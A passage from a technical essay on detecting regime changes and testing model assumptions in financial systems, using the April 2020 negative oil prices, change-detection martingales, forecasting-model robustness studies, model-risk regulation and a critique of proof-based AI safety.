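In the original version, new values join the pool for later comparisons, so after a change the new regime gradually starts to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) is one of several recent papers that keep a fixed reference sample to limit this. The bets can also lose money during a long quiet period, and later bets have to win it back before the method can raise an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection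 with conformal martingales* (2026) that the delay in detecting a change can therefore grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. They start a new series of bets at every step, which reduces the growth to roughly the logarithm of that length.

### One monitor in full

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, combine a fixed reference sample with restarted bets. The user chooses a score to watch, such as a model's forecast error, and collects *n* reference scores from a normal period. The user also sets *α*, the accepted chance of a false alarm, and *δ*, the accepted chance that the reference sample is misleading. The monitor then works as follows:

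1. Calculate the allowance for sampling error, *ε* = √(ln(2/*δ*) / 2*n*), and the scaling factor *κ* = 1/(½ + *ε*). Set the wealth *M* to 1.
2. Before each observation, choose a bet *η* between −1 and 1. A positive bet gains from high scores and a negative bet from low ones.
3. Observe the new score and calculate *p*, the share of reference scores at or below it.
4. Multiply *M* by *b*(*η*, *p*) = 1 + *κ*[*η*(*p* − ½) − |*η*|*ε*].
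5. If *M* is at least 1/*α*, raise the alarm and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

To choose the bet, the algorithm divides an imaginary portfolio between cash, an "up" asset that always bets 1 and a "down" asset that always bets −1. Their returns in round *t* are *x<sub>t</sub>* = (1, *b*(1, *p<sub>t</sub>*), *b*(−1, *p<sub>t</sub>*)). A fixed division between the three is a list of shares *w*, and the portfolio for round *t* is

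*w<sub>t</sub>* = [∫ *w* *B<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) d*μ* + *r<sub>t</sub>*(1, 0, 0)] / [∫ *B<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) d*μ* + *r<sub>t</sub>*]

*B<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) is the sum of what the division *w* would have earned from every possible starting round. It begins at *π*<sub>1</sub>, and after each round the algorithm multiplies it by the return on *w* and adds *π*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, the money reserved for a fresh start. The reserves are *π<sub>s</sub>* = ln 2 × [1/ln(*s* + 1) − 1/ln(*s* + 2)], and *r<sub>t</sub>* = ln 2/ln(*t* + 2) is the money still held in cash. The integrals average over all divisions, weighted by a standard distribution *μ* (the Dirichlet with all parameters ½). The bet *η* is the "up" share minus the "down" share.

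If nothing has changed and the reference sample is sound, no bet has a positive expected gain, so expected wealth never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*, however long the monitor runs. With *α* and *δ* both at 5%, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on a stream of ordinary photographs that suddenly became corrupted. After 8,000 ordinary images and with 1,000 reference scores, the median detection delay was 51 images, versus 245 for an earlier method that also used a fixed reference sample. In simulations with a shift of one standard deviation after 4,000 normal values, the monitor caught 90% of changes within 72 observations, while the earlier method needed 245. The proved limit on the average delay is much looser, at about 2,800 observations for the strongest shift the formula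 allows, again after 4,000 normal values and with *α* at 5%. The theory is therefore more useful for showing how slowly the delay grows than for predicting its length.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The monitor responds slowly to a single extreme value because it uses only ranks. A price one cent below the lowest reference price has the same rank as one of minus $37.63. With 1,000 reference scores and *δ* at 5%, one observation can multiply wealth by at most 1.84, so going from 1 to the alarm level of 20 takes at least five observations. A monitor of daily oil settlements could not have reacted in time, because the May contract expired the day after its only negative settlement. A monitor that used prices every few seconds could have raised an alarm that afternoon, but those prices violate the assumption of independent observations.

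Daily prices violate it too, since each price is close to the one before. A monitor of price levels would eventually raise an alarm because of ordinary drift. Forecast errors are better to monitor, but they tend to be large in some months and small in others, so a reference sample from a calm year can make a normal month with large errors look like a new regime.

The choice of score can also hide a change completely. These bets gain only if the average rank moves away from the middle. Suppose a currency becomes ten times as volatile but still rises and falls equally often. Its daily changes rank near the top or the bottom of the reference sample, but their average rank stays at one half, so the monitor gains nothing by betting in either direction. Scoring each change by its size, ignoring its sign, would reveal the shift quickly.

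Users also have to choose a kind of false alarm protection. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas contrast a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm with a minimum average time until one occurs. A monitor with a finite average time will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, but its delay in detecting a real change need not grow with the length of the quiet period before it. An average of 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years, would suit most brokers. Because the average alone could still permit many early false alarms, their method also limits the chance of one in the first *m* days to *m*/10,000, or 2.5% over 250 days.

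They also prove a limit on monitors that work without assumptions about the distributions and have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the period before the change has a fixed length, such a monitor has little more than a 5% chance of catching some changes. This is because a few observations from the old regime followed by a long stream from the new one look much like a stream that never changed.

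### After the alarm

An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but someone still has to decide how to respond. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a software package for such tests in which responses such as retraining are, by design, kept out of the monitoring code.

Deleting the value and carrying on can make matters worse, as it did when Interactive Brokers' price feed rejected negative oil prices as errors.

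There is still a strong case for filters. Suppose a price feed attaches a false minus sign to an oil price once a month. Over the 37 years before April 2020, that would produce 444 false negative prices and no true ones. A filter that deleted every negative price would have been right each time, and any of those errors could otherwise have triggered the sale of positions in healthy accounts. Even with the true negative price of 20 April 2020 included, the filter would be wrong about only one negative price in 445.

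Real negative prices and corrupted messages leave different evidence. A corrupted message is usually isolated, with normal prices before and after it. On 20 April the price fell through $5 and $1 before it went below zero, further negative trades followed for more than 20 minutes, and other feeds carried the same prices. A filter that compares a suspicious price with the prices around it and with a second source can therefore block most errors without blocking a real collapse.

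While that check is running, the system should keep the original value and mark the current price as unknown. It should not use the last valid price, because accounts may then look healthy when they are not. It can also stop accepting new positions in the contract and alert a person. A false alarm then interrupts trading in one product for a few minutes.

Analysts face a similar decision when they prepare data for the next model. Risk.net's *Quants puzzle over how to handle negative oil prices* reported in May 2020 that some quantitative firms had removed the negative price from their data as an outlier, while others turned to fundamental analysis to judge whether prices could go negative again.

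Removing an outlier can be reasonable for some purposes. Suppose a fund holds less of an asset when its price has been more volatile, and measures volatility over 250 trading days. If oil normally moves by about $2 a day, the fall on 20 April 2020 and the rebound the next day raise that measure to about $5. The fund would hold 60% less oil for a year because of two days in an expiring contract that it may never have traded.

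Deleting the same two days is much harder to defend in a model that sets deposits or estimates the worst possible loss, because it removes the only oil settlement below zero. A firm could reasonably leave them out when deciding how much oil to hold and keep them in when calculating how much it could lose.

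## Writing down and testing a model's assumptions

Filters and change detectors act on prices that have already arrived. A firm can find many of the outcomes its system leaves out earlier by listing what each part of the system assumes and then running the system on values that break those assumptions.

### What an auditable specification contains

For each quantity a system handles, a useful specification gives the range of values the system permits, the reason for that range, and where the code or architecture enforces it. It also gives an observation that would contradict the range and what the firm will do if it makes that observation. An outsider can then check every entry against the software and the market.

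The table does this for an imaginary broker. The broker's price feed drops any oil price of zero or below. Its forecaster takes the logarithms of past prices, standardises and clips them, and estimates the 1% quantile of tomorrow's price. Each contract covers 1,000 barrels, so the broker sets the deposit at 1,000 times the gap between today's price and that quantile, capped at the contract's notional value. A credit system then values the accounts and sells the positions of any customer whose account doesn't cover the deposit.

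| Quantity | Permitted range | Reason | Enforced in | Contradicted by | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming price | Above $0 | Minus signs have always come from corrupted messages | Feed filter | A negative price on a second feed, or notice that the exchange will accept one | Keep the raw value, mark the price unknown, stop new positions |
| Price history | Above $0 | A logarithm needs a positive number | Data preparation | A settlement at or below zero | Switch to a forecaster that uses dollar changes |
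| Network input | Within 5 standard deviations of the average | Typing errors would disrupt training | Clip before the first layer | A genuine price beyond the limit | Ignore the forecast and set deposits by hand |
| Forecast price | Above $0 | Owners can store oil until somebody wants it | Exponential after the last layer | No storage left to rent at Cushing | Set deposits from a fixed loss scenario |
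| Deposit | At most the notional value | A buyer can lose only the purchase price | Margin function | Any real chance of a price below zero | Remove the cap |
| Account balance | Above $0 | The system sells positions before the money runs out | Credit system | A price move larger than the deposit, or too few buyers | Raise deposits and limit positions |

The reason recorded for an assumption determines how early evidence can contradict it. If a model assumes that oil prices can't fall below zero because they never have, only a negative price can contradict that reason. If the reason is that owners can store oil, a shortage of storage contradicts it, and storage at Cushing was running out before the price collapsed in April 2020. The entry "a logarithm needs a positive number" explains why the code has a limit but gives no grounds for expecting oil prices to stay above zero. An auditor who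 finds such an entry should ask for a reason that concerns oil.

The table also shows that four of the six limits depend on prices staying above zero, so repairing one of them may achieve nothing. Suppose the forecast standard deviation of daily price changes is 5%. The forecast's 1% quantile is then 11% below the current price, and the deposit is about $550 when oil costs $5 a barrel. Removing the cap on deposits would change nothing, because the deposit can't exceed the notional value unless the forecaster predicts a negative price.

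If the broker repairs the forecaster first, using dollar changes with a standard deviation of $2, the calculated deposit becomes about $4,650 at every price. The cap then reduces the deposit whenever oil is below $4.65. At $1, it cuts the deposit to $1,000. The repair exposes a fault in the cap that had no effect while the forecaster had the same fault.

### Boundary and sign-reversal tests

A tester can derive a test from each row of the specification. For the incoming price, the tester could enter one cent, zero, minus one cent, minus $37.63 and an absurd value such as minus $1,000. The tester should enter these values at the feed, in a test copy of the whole system, and follow them through to the margin call. Testing the parts separately can miss the problem, since a credit system may handle a negative price correctly but never receive one.

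The tester also needs to work out the right answer by hand. At minus $37.63, the trader with $25,000 and one contract bought at $20 owes the broker $32,630. If the feed rejects that price and the last one it accepted was 50 cents, the system shows a balance of $5,500. A tester who only checked that the software kept running would record a pass.

In a sweep, the tester gradually moves one input across a wide range and plots the outputs. The imaginary broker's original forecaster keeps the deposit at 11% of the price, so a customer with $10,000 can open four contracts at $20, 18 at $5 and 91 at $1. A tester could find that increase odd without suspecting anything about negative prices. At Interactive Brokers, a sweep down to $1 would have shown the deposit on long positions starting to shrink at about $8.46, so a test using only positive prices could have revealed the flaw.

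Reversing the signs of the prices tests the software without requiring a known correct answer. Someone who buys at $20 and sees the price fall to minus $37.63 loses $57,630, as does someone who sells at minus $20 and sees it rise to $37.63. If the software gives two different figures, some part of it handles negative prices differently from positive ones. The Bachelier formula has the same symmetry. With the volatility in the earlier example, a call struck at zero is worth $18.45 when the futures price is $18.27, and so is a put struck at zero when the futures price is minus $18.27.

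A mismatch in profit and loss between buyers and short sellers is a bug, but a mismatch in deposits may be intentional. A broker may have good reasons to ask short sellers for larger deposits, since shortages can send prices up very fast. The margin team should therefore review any mismatch in deposits.

### The UK survey on negative interest rates

British regulators ran a large exercise of this kind by questionnaire. In August 2020 the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee said it would keep considering a negative Bank Rate as one of its tools. On 12 October Sam Woods, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, wrote to the chief executives of those firms. In *Information request* (Woods, 2020), he asked how ready their systems were for a zero rate, a negative rate, or a tiered system in which the Bank pays different rates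 on different parts of a bank's reserves. He asked about temporary workarounds as well as permanent changes, and requested replies by 12 November. He stressed that the exercise did not signal a negative rate and that firms did not have to start preparing for one.

Woods (2021) reported the results in *Feedback* on 4 February. Firms could already handle near-zero rates to at least two decimal places, and most expected a zero rate to cause less trouble than a negative one. A few needed no work to handle a negative rate, but most had to make changes.

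The difficulty was mainly in retail banking. Many firms said their older retail systems were not built for a negative Bank Rate and would need substantial changes before they could accept and process one. Wholesale systems, which serve companies and other banks, were often newer and easier to adapt, and many could already process negative rates because the firms had dealt with them in other countries. Insurers reported fewer problems, since their contracts with policyholders rarely mention Bank Rate.

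Most firms needed up to six months for workarounds, and most needed up to 12 to 18 months for permanent changes. The PRA concluded that allowing less than six months would increase operational risk and could threaten the safety of some firms. It asked firms to have workarounds ready within six months, but did not expect them to begin permanent changes they had not already planned, because this could have displaced other important projects.

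The workarounds left the core systems largely unchanged and corrected their results. This can work, but it needs an override everywhere the rate is used. Several firms expected tracker mortgages, whose rates follow Bank Rate, to need the most preparation. Suppose a customer owes £200,000 at one percentage point above Bank Rate, with no minimum in the contract, and Bank Rate goes to minus 0.25%. The customer should pay 0.75%. If the core system stores Bank Rate as zero and nobody corrects it, the customer pays 1%, which is £500 a year too much, and the error isn't obvious from the statements.

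The Bank never used a negative rate, so the workarounds were never tested in live use, and the survey relied on firms' own reports. It still gives a useful measure of how long such repairs take. CME first gave notice about negative oil prices 17 days before they occurred, whereas most of these banks needed up to six months for a temporary fix, even though central banks elsewhere had already used negative rates.

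### Simulating data from the model

A prior predictive check makes some exclusions obvious. Before fitting the model, the modeler draws parameter values from the prior and simulates outcomes from each draw. To find exclusions, the modeler then looks for real outcomes that never appear in the simulations. For example, a log-normal model of oil prices never produces a negative price, whatever its volatility and however many years are simulated.

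The check can also expose a model that cannot produce calm periods. Suppose an analyst in January 2015 models daily changes in the euro–franc rate with a bell curve and a prior that puts their standard deviation at 0.3% or more. The chance of seven consecutive changes of 0.02% or less is then at most about one in 800 million, yet this happened in the seven trading days before the ceiling ended. An analyst who ran the check on 14 January would have learned, before the jump, that the model left out whatever was holding the rate still.

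Comparing a model's simulations with real outcomes reveals an excluded outcome only if the analyst chooses data that contain it. Oil's price history before April 2020 contained no negative prices, so an analyst who compared the simulations only with that history would have found nothing missing. Including the negative gas and electricity prices of 2019 would have revealed the exclusion, but the analyst would first have had to decide that those markets were relevant.

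In a posterior predictive check, the modeler simulates many datasets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them with the same feature of the real data. If a bell curve for daily price changes has a standard deviation of $2 and the real year of 250 trading days includes a one-day fall of $10, only about seven in 100,000 simulated years contain a fall that large, which is strong evidence that the model's tails are too thin. But a log-normal model fitted to positive prices passes a check for negative prices, because neither the data nor the simulations contain any. The check also tends to be lenient because the modeler uses the same data to fit and test the model.

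Someone also has to choose which features to compare. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) gives that task to a language model, which writes candidate measures as code. An ordinary significance test then checks whether the data and the simulations really differ on each measure. In experiments with planted faults, the method reliably found real discrepancies without reporting false ones, and its criticisms helped a language model improve on statistical models that people had designed. This relies less on one modeler's imagination, but the method still looks for discrepancies in data that somebody has collected. Before oil prices first went negative, it would have had no recorded negative price to compare with the simulations.

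### Probing a closed forecaster

A firm that buys a forecast often cannot see the code or the training data, but it can change the input and observe how the output changes. For example, it can add $100 to every past price, request a new forecast, and subtract $100 from the result. The answer should match the original forecast if the forecaster does not treat zero specially or otherwise depend on the price level. The benchmark settings for TimesFM-3 keep forecasts at or above zero when the series has never been negative. With those settings, the two answers would differ whenever the shifted forecast fell below zero after the subtraction, which would reveal the floor even to a tester who did not know it had been programmed.

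This probe misses limits that move with the data. Chronos-2 and Kronos both subtract the average from each history, so a shift makes no difference to either model, even though Kronos clips its inputs. Finding a clip requires a different probe, such as making one past price steadily more extreme.

Researchers in 2026 built several larger versions of these tests. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, present a method called CaFE, which starts from real series and strengthens one feature at a time. It might steepen a trend, for example, or widen the gap between two levels that a series switches between. The change continues into the forecast period, so the correct forecast changes too. If Δ*y* is the change in the true future values and Δ*ŷ* is the change in the forecast, the score is

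√[ Σ(Δ*ŷ* − Δ*y*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ(Δ*y*)<sup>2</sup> ]

A perfect response scores 0 and a forecast that does not change scores 1. If the true future prices all rise by $10 and the forecasts rise by $4, the score is 0.6.

On one set of short-range forecasts, seven foundation models scored from 0.63 (TimesFM-3) to 0.85 (Moirai 2), so even the best fell well short of a full response. They were especially weak at following a stronger trend, where a straight line fitted to the history did better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks may tend to pull forecasts towards the average.

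Some features involve a second series that should help predict the target, as storage levels might help predict oil prices. In most cases, removing the second series barely affected accuracy or even improved it. A broker who adds storage data to such a forecaster therefore can't assume that the forecasts use it.

Training a model to respond better can make its forecasts less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues retrained Chronos-2 only to improve its response score, that score improved by 21% on new series, but its forecast error rose by 12%. Training for both goals improved the response score by 20% and reduced the error by 4%. Response scores were only slightly more useful than ordinary accuracy for choosing a model. A shortlist of three based on response scores included the best model in 145 of 211 cases, compared with 138 for a shortlist based on accuracy.

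CaFE would not reveal that negative prices had been wrongly excluded. If a benchmark specifies that a series cannot be negative, CaFE applies that rule to every altered version of the series. Its regime test also only widens the gap between levels already in the history and never introduces a new level.

*Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes, 2026) tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on artificial series. The researchers changed one setting of the process that generated a series, kept the random noise identical, and measured whether the models' forecasts changed accordingly. Each history and each forecast was 200 steps long, and they repeated every setting with 50 different sets of noise. Both models reproduced regular cycles of every length tested.

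A series whose trend reversed at fixed intervals was harder. Chronos-2 lost the pattern when the intervals were 50 steps or longer, and TimesFM-2.5 lost it when they were 25 or longer. A history of 200 steps contains only three reversals at intervals of 50 and one at intervals of 100, and no forecaster could infer a regular pattern from one reversal. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the models failed because the regimes were long or because the history contained so few changes.

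Another of the paper's findings is less convincing. In one experiment, each value was a fixed fraction of the previous value plus random noise. Both models returned nearly flat forecasts. Neighboring values on a flat line are very similar, so the paper treats these forecasts as evidence that the models overestimate persistence. But the noise is unpredictable, so the best single forecast for most of these series is nearly flat, and a perfect forecaster would show the same apparent bias. Comparing the history with simulated futures drawn from the models would be a fairer test.

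Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, studied the opposite problem, a forecasting model that responds to a false signal. They corrupted the histories of series from six energy, electricity and weather datasets but left the values to be predicted unchanged. Some faults were brief, such as a displaced spike or a broken relationship between series. In others, the series appeared to enter a new regime while blocks of data went missing, or one sensor's failure spread to other sensors. The study covered 21 models and five levels of fault severity.

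The brief faults raised each model's typical error by at most 18%. The false regime change raised it by 9% for LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, and by 87,000% for TimesFM. All 884 cases in which an error grew at least tenfold came from the false regimes and the spreading sensor failures. Models that were more accurate on clean data tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.54). TimesFM was the only foundation model among the most accurate on clean data, where it ranked second. Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th, although Zhao and colleagues describe foundation models as both the most accurate and the most fragile.

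These results are weak evidence of how a model would handle a real regime change. A program that ignored its input and always forecast the same number would get a perfect robustness score, because corrupting the input could not affect it. Repeating the last value led to a typical error increase of about 27,000% under the false regime, but following the latest values is sensible when the new regime is real. A broker needs a forecaster that ignores a corrupted price and responds to a true one. TS-Fault tests only whether a model ignores corrupted values, while CaFE tests only whether it responds to real changes, and a model could do well on either test by being bad at the other. Zhao and colleagues also did not test financial data.

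### What model-risk rules require

US bank regulators once asked for something close to a boundary test. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told banks to try extreme input values to find where a model stops working, and to include scenarios beyond ordinary expectations. It also told them to validate a model's inputs and reports as well as its calculations, and to monitor any model that worked only for a certain range of inputs. The accompanying letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, asked for documentation that would let people unfamiliar with a model understand its limitations and key assumptions.

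The regulators replaced the earlier guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats assessing and documenting a model's assumptions as part of sound validation, but its separate section on documentation is only two sentences long, and it no longer includes the instruction to test extreme inputs. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

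It also defines "model" more narrowly, leaving out simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A filter that rejects negative prices probably falls outside the definition, and a bank could argue the same about a margin cap that takes the lower of two numbers. Both caused losses at Interactive Brokers, although neither version was written for brokers. The definition makes sense if the aim is to spare banks from validating every spreadsheet, but it directs attention to the forecasting model and away from the code that supplies its inputs and uses its outputs.

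The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but covers other AI models. A forecaster like Chronos does not clearly fit either category, because it uses a language model's design to generate possible futures. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

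The UK rules are broader. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, applies to every kind of model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the firm built or bought it. It covers banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The regulator expects documentation detailed enough for an independent expert to identify a model's main assumptions and limitations, and one of the statement's five principles is independent validation. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended the same standard to these firms' stress-test models from 16 April 2026, a day before the US agencies relaxed their own standard. Breeden and Woods wrote to the chancellor that the principles deliberately took account of AI models and that regulators intended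 to build on the principles in 2026.

### Proofs against an explicit world model

A more ambitious idea is to prove that a system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose pairing an AI system with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the approach with a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI.

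The obvious objection is that the proof can be no better than the world model, and the margin cap is a good example. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the price a customer pays and *P*<sub>1</sub> the price later. The world model says that *P*<sub>1</sub> is always above zero, and the specification says that no loss may exceed the deposit. If the broker takes a deposit equal to *P*<sub>0</sub>, the proof takes one line:

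*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub> < *P*<sub>0</sub>

Any proof checker would accept it. On 20 April 2020, a customer who had bought at $2.50 with a deposit of $2,500 lost $40,130.

Defenders of the approach can answer that the faulty assumption is now written down, so an oil trader could dispute it, and that a cautious world model can allow for more than anyone expects. But if the world model allows prices down to minus $100, the same proof requires a deposit of $102,500 on a contract worth $2,500, and hardly anyone would trade. The deposit would be affordable if it had to cover losses only 99.9% of the time, but the broker would then have to decide how likely each negative price is, and the proof does not provide those probabilities.

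Proofs are more reliable when they concern only the software. A broker could try to prove that every price the exchange can send reaches the credit system unchanged. The proof would require an exact description of the exchange's message format, but no theory of the oil market. At Interactive Brokers, the attempt would have failed at the price feed.

### Assumptions nobody has listed

A specification, like a proof, contains only the assumptions that somebody has identified. Interactive Brokers could have listed its filter on negative prices, but not the assumption behind its margin cap, because nobody there had noticed that assumption.

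Sweeps, sign reversals and shifts are easier for the tester, who has to name a quantity to vary but not the assumption that the variation will break. They also take little effort and could have revealed the most expensive surprises in this case. If a firm has time for only one exercise, running a sweep from the feed to the margin call is better than writing a long document.

Comparing models with different foundations can also expose an assumption that nobody wrote down. The Black and Bachelier formulas give similar values for a put struck at the current price, but only the Bachelier formula gives any value to a put struck at zero. That difference could lead someone who had never thought about negative prices to notice that the Black formula rules them out. Two models that both use logarithms would agree at every strike, so comparing them would not reveal the assumption. The Federal Reserve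 and OCC rightly warned banks in 2011 not to take too much comfort from a close match.

A tester can also start from the harm and work backwards, asking what would have to happen for a customer to owe $30,000 more than the deposit, without first guessing the cause. The search must cover the prices the contract allows rather than the model's range. A tester who searched only positive prices would conclude that a customer who bought at $2.50 could never owe that much, but the contract set no minimum price.

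None of these tests can vary something that the system does not represent. The imaginary broker's credit system assumes that the broker can sell a customer's position whenever it needs to, but has no variable for the number of willing buyers, who were scarce on 20 April. A tester could try every price without discovering that the number of buyers mattered, and would be more likely to learn it from someone who had tried to sell oil with nowhere to store it.
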